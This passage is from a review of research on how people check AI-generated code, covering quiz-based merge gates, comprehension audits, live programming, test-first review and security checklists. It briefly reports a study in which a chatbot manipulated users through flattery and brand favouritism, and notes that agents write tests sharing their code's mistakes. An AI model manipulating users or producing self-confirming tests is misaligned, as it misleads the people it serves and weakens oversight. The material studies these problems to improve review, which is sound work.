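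### Experiments in which forcing didn't help

Forcing designs don't work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

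One possible reason is that thinking longer helps only if a person has some way to find the right answer. Someone looking at a photograph of a meal can spot bread that the AI overlooked, but predicting from a description whether a patient will become violent is much harder. Code review is more like the meal task because a reviewer can trace the code or run it. However, a reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding system may, like participants in the psychiatric task, have trouble finding the right answer even with more thought.

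Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a presentation. The chatbot sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring certain brands. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other rates. The experiment found no sign that writing a response made the warnings more effective, though with 150 participants split among five groups, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

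Another way to make people think is to give them a partial explanation to complete themselves. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. This fits the finding from experiments with mazes that people catch more errors when checking is easy. A tool that makes reviewers answer a question should probably keep the code and test results visible while they answer.

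### What engagement does for novices

The most extensive comparison of such tasks with code is about learning. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built seven techniques that make novice programmers do some work before they can use generated code. Four of them resemble things that a reviewer could do:

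- **Trace-and-Predict:** follow the code line by line with a sample input and predict the values of variables at key steps.
- **Explain-before-Usage:** answer machine-written questions about parts of the code.
- **Verify-and-Review:** find and fix errors that the AI has deliberately put into the code.
- **Lead-and-Reveal:** say what each step of the solution needs to do before the tool reveals the line of code for it.

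In the other three, students typed over the finished code, put scrambled lines in order or wrote the program from an outline.

In the first study, 82 students from intermediate programming courses each used one technique or a baseline that showed the code with an explanation. The researchers measured how much friction the technique added and how well students then solved similar problems without AI. Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict offered the best balance between learning and friction. Each condition had only about ten students, so the ranking is uncertain.

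The researchers improved these two techniques and compared them with the baseline in a second study, in which 42 students each worked under several conditions. Lead-and-Reveal brought students' beliefs about their own ability closer to their actual ability than the other two did, without increasing their cognitive load.

Lead-and-Reveal resembles the "update" design in the meal study, because people must say what they expect before seeing the AI's answer. The experts whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed also compared each change with the solution they had expected. A reviewer could do the same by reading the description and writing down how the change should handle a few difficult cases before opening the diff. Judging their own understanding more accurately could also help reviewers decide when to reread something.

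But nobody in these studies had to catch an agent's mistake in a pull request. Of the techniques tested, Explain-before-Usage is most like a quiz before merging, and Verify-and-Review is most like searching for seeded defects. Kazemitabaar and colleagues chose two other techniques for further study. Both might still work as review aids, because a technique that teaches novices little can still expose a fault in the code.

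### Finding faults in self-written, generated and unfamiliar code

If explaining or predicting works by improving understanding, people who understand code better should find more of its faults. The most direct evidence on this comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), which reports a November 2026 experiment with 35 participants, including students, academic staff and professional developers.

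Each participant got three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote the code for one task themselves, used a chat with Qwen3-32B (an open language model) for another, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and didn't tell participants that a test of understanding would follow.

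The experimenter then put faults into the code by hand, four in each program the participant had produced and five in an unfamiliar program for the third task. The faults included off-by-one errors, reversed conditions and swapped arithmetic operators. Participants had to find and mark the faults just by reading the code.

| Measure | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
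| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found faults that participants attributed to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People found 11% more faults in code they had written than in code they had generated. This is a gain of 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra fault in every three programs. The researchers ran their statistical test on the time taken per fault found, which was 21.7% lower for code people had written themselves (p = 0.043). But writing the code by hand had taken almost 25 minutes, ten minutes longer than generating it.

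Memory explains much of the difference. After the search, participants said for each fault whether they had found it because they remembered the original code. Of the other faults, they found roughly 76% in self-written code and 72% in generated code. These rough estimates, based on averages and self-reports, suggest that self-written code had only a small advantage beyond memory.

Memory of this kind can't help someone reviewing an agent's pull request. In the experiment, participants got the self-written and generated programs to pass the researchers' tests before the experimenter added the faults. An agent's fault is usually there from the start, so the reviewer has no correct version to remember. The reviewer's situation is also closest to the third condition, in which people found the fewest faults and raised the most false alarms.

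Other results link understanding to detection more directly. Before they knew about the search, participants rated how well they understood each of their solutions. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with 19.6% less time per fault. People who had taken most of their code from the model, or had copied the task description into their prompts, took longer per fault. These are correlations, and better programmers may both understand more and search faster. The results don't show that making a reviewer answer questions would have the same effect as having worked on the code.

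In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) show that access to a diff doesn't guarantee understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half of the conditions used a coding agent that edited the students' files, showed them diffs to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent did better on the initial task but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Agent users who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less than those who didn't.

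The questions covered which elements the code contained, what a snippet was for and how the site would behave if a snippet changed. Students who used the agent did worse on every type except the last, which is most like predicting an output. The study didn't count the defects students found, so low scores on the other questions may be weak evidence of how many defects these students would have missed.

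### Tools that block a merge until someone passes a quiz

A comprehension gate blocks a merge until someone shows that they understand the change. Two small GitHub tools do this with machine-written quizzes.

*PR Quiz*, by the developer dkamm, tests the reviewer:

1. A reviewer approves a pull request, which starts the tool.
2. The tool checks the size of the change. By default, it skips changes of fewer than 100 lines and ignores files that other programs generate.
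3. An OpenAI model writes multiple-choice questions about the pull request.
4. The tool puts the quiz on a temporary web page.
5. The reviewer has three attempts and ten minutes to pass. A team can change both limits.

The size limit saves time and money, but it would let the three-line `page_count` function through without a quiz.

Commitment of a different person is the aim of Commit Comprehension Gate, which its developer presents in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* (IslandBytes). It tests the author of the pull request:

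1. When someone opens a pull request, the tool sends the diff to Claude, Anthropic's language model.
2. Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the logic of the change.
3. The tool posts them as a comment and blocks the merge.
4. The author answers in the comment thread. The tool ignores answers from anyone else.
5. Three correct answers unblock the merge. After a wrong answer, the author can try again as often as necessary.
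6. If the author adds new commits, the tool replaces the questions.

IslandBytes puts the typical cost at 5 to 10 cents per pull request. This gate suits a developer who had an agent write the code and then opened the pull request, but it does nothing to make a second person review the change carefully.

Neither developer reports testing whether the quiz helps people find defects, and no published experiment appears to have tested this for any comprehension gate. Both tools also generate their questions from the change itself, so their answer keys can treat faulty behaviour as correct.

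A quiz before approval could be worth the time even if it rarely exposed a fault. Suppose ordinary review leaves one missed fault in every ten pull requests. A second reviewer who spends 40 minutes on each pull request and finds half of these faults would find 0.075 faults per hour. A five-minute quiz would match that rate if it exposed one in sixteen of the missed faults. But if reviewers can answer the questions from the pull request description, the quiz may expose none and still add five minutes to every merge.

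### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a much more thorough check for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research or engineering, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

The auditors would choose a contribution, which might span hundreds of commits and many pull requests, partly at random and partly based on warning signs such as little human review. They would study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes, and the team would explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves and how it can fail. Team members could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one person would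 have to answer adequately on each important aspect.

The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to hold back everything that depends on the contribution until the team had fixed what caused the failure. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its permission to release anything. Teams could appeal, and the company couldn't use the results against individual employees.

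To pass on the code itself, a team would have to explain edge cases and distinguish what someone specified from what the AI delivered. A good auditor would therefore ask about exactly the kind of case that breaks `page_count`. The auditors can cover only a small part of the code, however, and the main aim is to detect a general loss of understanding. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

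1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With f at 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has yet used these audits in practice. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit in total. The pilot would measure how well auditors agree, how many gaps in understanding they find and whether the process is practical, but not whether audited teams find more defects. They do expect people to check their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them.

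### Evasion and possible remedies

The easiest way past a quiz is to guess. If each of three questions has four options, random answers are all correct once in 64 tries on average, so guessing is unattractive with three attempts but feasible with unlimited ones. Commit Comprehension Gate also stores the answers in a hidden part of its own comment, in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse in seconds. Storing the answers on a server and writing new questions after each failure would solve both problems.

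Pasted AI answers are harder to prevent. A reviewer can give the diff and the questions to a chatbot and copy the result without reading it. The answer may contain the warning the reviewer needed, such as "11, although ten pages would be enough", but a multiple-choice form records only the 11. The audits address this with live follow-up questions, which take too much time to use on every pull request. A team could instead pick a few approved changes each week and have a colleague ask the reviewer about one difficult case in person.

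Reviewers can fill a required text field with "Checked, looks good." A language model could reject answers with no content, but it might accept a fluent paraphrase of the description. Requiring something that a program can check would be more reliable. For example, the reviewer could enter an input that the existing tests don't cover, along with the result it should produce, and the tool could run the code to compare. A reviewer who entered 100 items and expected 10 pages would discover the fault in `page_count`. Someone in a hurry could still enter 96 items and miss it, so the tool might have to require a boundary case.

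Teams can also check whether the questions require reading the code. Balepur and colleagues had two students answer twelve of their recall questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so they couldn't infer the answers from the wording. A gate could automate a similar test by giving a model only the pull request's title and description and discarding every question it answers correctly. This would remove "What does this function calculate?" and keep the question about 100 items.

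Finally, people have less reason to cheat if they aren't punished for failing and the questions are rare. The audits rely on the first condition and bar employers from punishing individuals for what they didn't understand. For a gate on pull requests, keeping questions rare may matter more. A reviewer quizzed on every routine change will soon look for the quickest way through, and will probably use it on the risky changes too.

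## Showing what the code does with live values and tests

Quizzes and required explanations add effort to a review. The opposite strategy is to make a real check take so little effort that people will do it, which fits the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Many already do the easiest real check, which is to run the code. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts by scientists of a programming task they had done with AI. In 52.8% of the accounts, the scientist ran the generated code. Scientists mentioned automated tests in only 3% of the accounts and review by another person in 2%. But an ordinary run shows only the final output for one input, which a faulty program can easily get right.

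### How live programming works

Live programming is a continuous display of the values inside a program as it runs. Suppose an AI system has written this Python function, which should find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text:

```python
def dominant_bigram(text):
    """Return the most frequent pair of adjacent letters.
    If several pairs tie, return the first alphabetically."""
    counts = {}
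    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

With live programming, checking it goes like this:

1. The programmer chooses an input, such as "cabcab".
2. The editor runs the function and shows the values beside each line. Next to `pair`, it lists "ca", "ab", "bc", "ca" and "ab".
3. Next to the line below, the final counts are 2 for "ca", 2 for "ab" and 1 for "bc". Next to the last line is the result, "ca".
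4. The programmer notices the tie and sees that the result should have been "ab". Python's `max` takes whichever tied pair appeared first in the text.
5. The programmer changes `max(counts` to `max(sorted(counts)`, and the displayed result immediately becomes "ab".

In an ordinary editor, the programmer would have to add print statements, run the code, match the output to the lines that produced it, and repeat these steps after each edit.

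### An experiment with live values

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that shows live values with 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight people had live values, and the other nine had the same editor with a Run button and an output panel instead.

Everyone did two fixed tasks. They had ten minutes for each, and all participants saw the same five AI suggestions for a given task. "Bigram" was the letter-pair problem above, and all five suggestions were wrong. In "Pandas", named after a Python library for working with tables, participants had to calculate statistics about dogs of different sizes and fill in missing values. Two of the five suggestions were correct. Participants also did one open task, which was either to rewrite a string according to a set of rules or to draw a box plot. It had no time limit,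 and they could prompt the AI as they liked.

The researchers scored the fixed tasks by comparing what participants believed about their code with whether it was correct. They counted submitting wrong code as finished as overreliance, and running out of time while still judging the suggestions as underreliance. The second label is loose, because a slow participant may not have distrusted the AI. Participants who ran out of time while fixing a fault they had correctly identified counted as successful.

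| Measure | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram: overreliance | 0 | 3 |
| Pandas: underreliance | 0 | 3 |
| Bigram: median share of time viewing the list of suggestions | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| Pandas: median share of time viewing the list of suggestions | 14.1% | 30.5% |

On each task, three of the nine people without live values failed, compared with none of the eight with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without live values failed at least once (one failed both), compared with none of the eight with them. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that comparison, but Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't report it, and pooling results after seeing them makes low p-values easier to get.

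The participants' behaviour is better evidence that the display mattered. In Bigram, five of the eight people with live values found the tie by looking at intermediate values, while only one person without them did. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code and two ran only one suggestion. One of them had also trusted an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

Live values significantly reduced cognitive load in the Pandas task, where participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration and felt more successful. They did not significantly reduce it in the Bigram task, where everyone with live values had to debug a faulty suggestion, while three participants without them wrongly thought they had finished. Total time didn't differ significantly in either task.

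The benefit therefore depended on the task. The Pandas task involved unfamiliar library functions, which are hard to understand by reading. One participant said of it, "I didn't look too closely in the actual code," which suggests that live values can replace reading the code as well as support it. In the box plot task, the two groups spent about the same share of their time on the list of suggestions, probably because the finished chart already showed what each line did.

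### Judging proposed tests before the code

A tool can also choose the inputs. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, an assistant that asks about behaviour before it shows any code. Suppose a programmer wants a function that accepts two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model writes several versions of the function and several tests, and the tool runs every test on every version. It then asks the programmer about one test, for example whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the programmer says no, the tool discards every version that accepts it.

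To ask as few questions as possible, TiCoder prefers tests that divide the remaining versions evenly:

score = min(versions that pass, versions that fail) ÷ max(versions that pass, versions that fail)

With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67. A test that all five pass scores 0, because agreeing with it wouldn't eliminate any of them.

In the user study, 15 programmers each did three short Python tasks. Each task came with four faulty suggestions by GPT-3.5 and a correct one that the researchers took from a public set of programming problems. The programmers had to say which suggestion, if any, was correct. For one task, they saw all five suggestions at once. For another, they first judged whether two proposed tests were right, and for the remaining one, they supplied the expected outputs of two tests themselves. They could run the code in all three conditions.

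| Measure | No tests | Judged tests | Supplied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Judging tests significantly improved decisions compared with no tests (p = 0.001), but supplying outputs didn't. Both significantly reduced cognitive load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

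Part of the improvement came from the tool rather than better judgment, because correct answers about the tests also removed one or two of the four faulty suggestions. If people without tests ruled out all four faulty suggestions 40% of the time, and each was equally hard, they ruled out any one of them roughly 80% of the time. With only two or three left, people with the same skill would decide correctly about 50% to 63% of the time. The observed 84% is higher, so the tests probably also helped people judge the code, but 15 participants are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

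People found it easier to judge an expected output than to produce one. One task asked for the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In the underscore task, however, both proposed tests had wrong outputs, and everyone who judged them noticed.

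A pull request reviewer judges one change rather than choosing among five suggestions, but could still benefit from deciding how the program should handle a few difficult inputs before reading the code. The participants had an advantage, though, because the interviewer answered their questions about what the function should do.

### Reading the tests before the production code

An agent's pull request often includes tests, which a reviewer can read first. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) studied this with 92 developers, 77 of whom had at least two years of professional experience. Each reviewed one or two changes to a small Java project. The two changes contained nine bugs and five maintainability issues, most of them added deliberately. Some reviewers saw the tests first, some saw the production code (the code being tested) first, and some saw only the production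 code. The first two groups could switch freely between the tests and the production code.

| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability issues in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

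Reviewers who started with the tests found significantly more bugs in the tests but significantly fewer maintainability issues in the production code. They seem to have shifted their attention rather than increased it. The differences in production bugs found and in time spent weren't significant, but with about 60 reviews per condition, the experiment can't rule out a modest loss or gain in production bugs found.

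When reviewing code written by agents, finding more bugs in tests could be worth missing some maintainability issues, because a bad test can let faulty code through. But reading tests first may also narrow the search to the cases the author considered. One developer told Spadini and colleagues that it was easier to work out how the production code could fail when they read it before the author's tests.

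Automated checks may also make reviewers less interested in the tests themselves. According to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), reviewers discussed defects and improvements in test code less after projects adopted GitHub's system for running checks automatically.

### Three passing tests and an untested tie

Suppose the agent that wrote `dominant_bigram` had included three tests:

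```python
assert dominant_bigram("aaa") == "aa"
assert dominant_bigram("abcab") == "ab"
assert dominant_bigram("banana") == "an"
```

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, so a coverage report would show 100%. The last test includes a tie, because "an" and "na" both appear twice in "banana", but "an" comes first both in the text and in the alphabet, so the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. The rule gives a wrong answer only when the alphabetically first of the tied pairs appears later in the text, as in "cabcab".

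Live values could still help with "banana". The display would show two pairs with a count of 2, and a reviewer might ask how the function chooses between them even though the result is correct. With "abcab", there is no tie. Ferdowsi and colleagues gave participants a text that did contain a revealing tie, so their results show what live values can do with a well-chosen input. A reviewer who has to choose the input might do worse.

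Worse, the agent may have misunderstood the rule for ties. It could then have added this test:

```python
assert dominant_bigram("cabcab") == "ca"
```

This test uses the right input, but it passes because its expected output contains the same mistake as the code. Rerunning it or watching the live values would only show that the code and the test agree. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the expected output with the function's description, preferably after predicting the output independently.

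Agents do write wrong tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the logs of a project written entirely by AI for cases in which a test failed and then passed later in the same session. Eight of these failures came from errors in the tests and four from errors in the code. The count misses any mistake that the code and its test share, because the test then passes the first time.

An independent statement of the expected behaviour can solve this problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with small Python functions that each contained one planted bug. The checks caught the bugs, but this shows little because the researchers had written them for exactly these bugs. The failures of AI reviewers are more informative. The reviewers found the bug in 0% to 100% of attempts, depending on how much specialist knowledge the function required. In all five reviews of one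 function that calculated rates, they criticised something else and declared the code correct.

Practitioners seem aware that an agent's tests are weak evidence. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human-authored ones. They also gave more priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves, although these are self-reports.

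### Executable evidence for whole pull requests

The experiments with live values and proposed tests used short, self-contained functions and models from 2023 or earlier. Current agents would usually fix the simple faults in code like this themselves, so the faults that remain are more likely to involve unusual inputs or interactions between files. Live programming also needs a complete program that can run on a small input, which may be hard to set up for a change to a large system.

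No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given human reviewers live values or specially chosen tests for whole pull requests and then counted the defects they found. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) had already found that researchers mostly evaluated review tools without human subjects.

The closest recent evidence comes from Meta, where a tool looks for tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, explain how its more successful variant works:

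1. A language model infers what a risky change is meant to do and how it could go wrong.
2. The tool puts each of these possible bugs into the old version of the code.
3. It generates tests that pass on the old version but fail on the versions with the added bugs.
4. It runs these tests on the real change. A failure means that the change altered some behaviour, though perhaps on purpose.

Rules and language models then filter out likely false alarms. In autumn 2025, the researchers messaged 41 engineers about failing tests and asked whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the changes turned out to be real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. If every answer took five minutes, the method found about 2.3 bugs per hour of engineers' time, more than the 1.5 estimated for a second reviewer. But that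 figure excludes the considerable time the researchers spent screening test failures, and without a control group, we can't tell how many of the bugs ordinary review would have caught.

*Testora* (2025) also compares the old and new behaviour of a pull request, but uses a language model to judge from the accompanying text whether each difference is intended. It found 19 real problems in open-source projects. On average, each pull request took 12.3 minutes of computing time and cost $0.003. If the text describes the wrong behaviour, the model could easily classify a fault as intended.

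*Treating Run-time Execution History as a First-Class Citizen* (2026) proposes storing the inputs, outputs and internal calls of each version of the code as its tests run. A review tool could then show which functions behave differently after a change, including functions whose code didn't change. Like the other two tools, it needs an earlier version to compare against, so it couldn't reveal the wrong rule for ties in a newly written `dominant_bigram`.

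## Checklists, security instructions and file order

A team can tell reviewers what to look for, or change the order in which they read the files, with little effort and without using a language model or running the program. This guidance doesn't locate a fault or make it easier to check, so it helps only if reviewers would recognise the fault once they looked for it.

### Three ways to guide a reviewer

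Suppose a change adds a registration page to a website. If saving a new user fails, the code writes the failed database command, including the user's password, to a log file. Anyone who can read the log can then read the password.

The simplest guidance is an instruction to look for one type of defect, for example "Check this change for security problems." Reviewers decide what counts as a problem and where to look for it.

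A checklist breaks a security review into questions, for example about passwords, error messages and permissions. It reminds reviewers of things they might forget, but they can answer the questions in any order, even after they have finished reading the code.

A guided procedure also fixes the order of the steps. A tool might show the reviewer the first method (a named block of code), present every question that applies to it, and move on to the next method only when the reviewer has answered them.

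How much a checklist demands depends on its wording. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, give an example of a weak item: "Is the inspected artifact correct?" A reviewer can tick this without opening the file. An invented item that asks for evidence is harder to fake:

"List each statement that writes to a log, and the user data it writes."

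To answer a checklist item that asks what the change logs, the reviewer has to find the log statement, and the answer ("the whole command, including the password") almost describes the fault. Someone in a hurry could still write "none", but a tool could search the change for log statements and reject that answer. The two main experiments on checklists in code review both used multiple-choice items, so they show little about items that require evidence.

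### An instruction to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested an instruction and two checklists with 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of Java online. The code registered users for a web service, and the researchers had put two security faults into it:

- **The log leak:** when a database command failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log.
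- **The weak hash:** the code used MD5 to scramble passwords before storing them. MD5 is an old and fast algorithm, so attackers can test guesses against the stored passwords quickly.

All participants were to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group got no further guidance. A second group read that the researchers were interested in security problems, along with a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist, and had to answer each item with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". One checklist had 22 items that the researchers selected from a list of 78 by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The other had only the seven items relevant to this change. Both checklists covered the two faults.

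| Guidance | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction alone, which was a few sentences long, raised detection of the log leak by 43 percentage points and of the weak hash by 40. These gains are among the largest in any experiment on code review.

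Braz and colleagues summarise the result as an eightfold increase in the likelihood of finding a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio for all three groups that got the instruction combined. The share of people who found at least one vulnerability tripled, from 24% (8 of 33) without the instruction to 72% (84 of 117) with it.

Adding a checklist to the instruction had no measurable effect. The difference between the two checklist groups combined and the group that got only the instruction was close to zero for both faults. The 95% confidence intervals extend almost 20 points either way, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The researchers had calculated the sample size needed to test the instruction, not to make this smaller comparison.

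Participants' comments suggest why the instruction worked. Several people who hadn't received it said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code, and three said that finding the weak hash wasn't their job. Many of them probably knew enough to recognise the faults but weren't looking for them. This fits the earlier experiment in which one comment about a null parameter helped people find another fault of that type.

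However, a checklist can't supply missing knowledge. One participant who had a checklist but missed the weak hash said of MD5, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." Others read the checklist only after their review or ignored it. Still, 32 of the 76 people who had a checklist found it helpful, and some went back to the log statement because of a checklist item.

### What the security experiment leaves open

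In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people without the instruction found an average of 0.24 faults and people with it found 1.07, a gain of 0.83. An equally skilled second reviewer without the instruction would add only about 0.2. For security faults that most people aren't looking for, telling one reviewer to look for them seems to help much more than adding a second reviewer without the instruction. Braz and colleagues don't report review times or false alarms for each group, so the number of extra defects found per added hour is unknown.

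A more serious gap is that the code contained no other known faults, because the researchers had removed them so that nothing would distract from the two vulnerabilities. People who concentrate on security may overlook a wrong calculation they would otherwise have noticed, and this experiment couldn't detect that. Such a loss is plausible, because reading the tests first also seemed to shift reviewers' attention rather than increase it.

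The instruction may also have worked partly as a hint. People who learn that researchers are interested in security problems may reasonably suspect that the code contains one. If a team puts the same sentence on every pull request, it is no longer a hint about the particular change, and reviewers may stop noticing it. A team could keep some of the effect by showing the instruction only on changes that handle passwords, payments or permissions, but the experiment did not test repeated use, since nobody saw the instruction more than once.

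Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish it. Those who finished may be more diligent than typical reviewers, but this is more likely to affect the overall detection rates than to affect the large difference between the groups.

### A checklist with and without a fixed order

In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared a checklist with a guided procedure. They expected both to help reviewers find more defects by reducing cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory.

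They recruited 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Each developer reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The small change contained three defects and the two large ones contained nine and ten. The researchers told everyone to look only for functional defects, and assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **No guidance:** 29 people reviewed the code however they liked.
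- **Checklist:** 23 people had 18 items beside the code. At least one item related to each defect, but none pointed directly to it.
- **Guided checklist:** 15 people had the same items, but a tool led them through the classes and methods one at a time. It highlighted the relevant code and showed only the items that applied to it. People had to mark these as checked before they could continue.

| Average result | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
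|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, large change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Minutes for all three reviews, mean (median) | 51 (42) | 52 (46) | 82 (53) |
| Cognitive load (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Participants found so few defects that the experiment provides little evidence about either kind of guidance. On each change, more than half of the people in every condition found no defects. Most participants (71.6%) didn't regularly review code, and 39 had already worked a full day. Participants also had trouble understanding the changes, answering an average of only 1.45 of four questions correctly after large change A.

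The researchers found a significant benefit from the guided checklist on the small change (p < 0.05), but it disappeared when they adjusted for cognitive load, stress, review time and hours worked. On large change B, people with the ordinary checklist found significantly more defects per minute. With three changes, two kinds of guidance and several outcomes, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

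The two checklists differ more clearly in how much time they added. Multiplying the detection rates by the number of defects gives about 1.1 defects per person without guidance, 1.5 with the checklist and 1.4 with the guided checklist. The ordinary checklist added only a minute on average, so even a small real benefit would make it worthwhile. The guided checklist added an average of 31 minutes, and reviewers found about a quarter of a defect more, or roughly 0.5 extra defects per added hour. A second reviewer of the same low skill, working without guidance, would have found about 1.2 defects per hour. However, a few very slow reviewers account for much of the guided checklist's added time, since the median rose by only about ten minutes.

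### Why a lower mental load didn't mean better reviews

The researchers measured cognitive load with a questionnaire after each review, asking people how demanding the task was and how much effort they had put into it. On large change B, the checklist lowered the average load from 5.3 to 4.7, a significant difference. The guided checklist had no significant effect.

But on the small change, people who reported a higher load found significantly more defects. Part of that load may reflect effort, since tracing a condition through three methods is harder than skimming a change and approving it. A tool that makes review feel easier may therefore have removed either needless work or the thinking that finds defects, and researchers can't distinguish the two with a questionnaire about load.

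The researchers had planned to test whether guidance improved detection by lowering cognitive load. They dropped this analysis because they found no clear effect on detection to explain.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the guided checklist may suit short reviews but give people too little freedom in long ones. In a later study, which supports this idea, they describe experienced reviewers' strategies as opportunistic, meaning that the reviewers adapted their approach to the code change instead of following a set procedure. A tool that always starts with the first class would make this harder.

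### An older warning about false alarms and stopping early

Checklists are much older than pull requests, and earlier experiments on them produced conflicting results. In one small study, Akinola and Osofisan put 18 errors into a 156-line Java program. Ten computer science students inspected it with a checklist, and ten others inspected it without any guidance.

After the inspection, Akinola and Osofisan grouped the students into four artificial teams per condition. On average, unguided teams found 43% of the errors and reported 2.8 false alarms, while teams with the checklist found 35% and reported 3.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

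Comparing only four averages per condition discards a lot of information, though, and the published results for each student look worse for the checklist. Unguided students found an average of 8.2 errors, compared with 6.0 for students with the checklist. A standard t-test on these individual results gives a p-value of about 0.005. False alarms were nearly equal, at 3.0 and 2.9, so there is no sign that the checklist made students more precise in exchange for finding fewer errors.

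The students with the checklist also spent less time, an average of 42 minutes compared with 59. Both groups found errors at about the same rate, between eight and nine per hour. The students with the checklist may have stopped when they reached the end of it because it felt like the end of the inspection. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and twenty students inspecting a program for the first time are a poor guide to professionals. But a team that introduces a checklist should see whether its reviewers finish sooner.

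*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions and Checklists* (2026), a newer study of students reviewing each other's programs, also found no significant differences in how well students judged correctness across four types of support, including checklists. Students spent the least time when they had no support.

### Defects in the first file and the last

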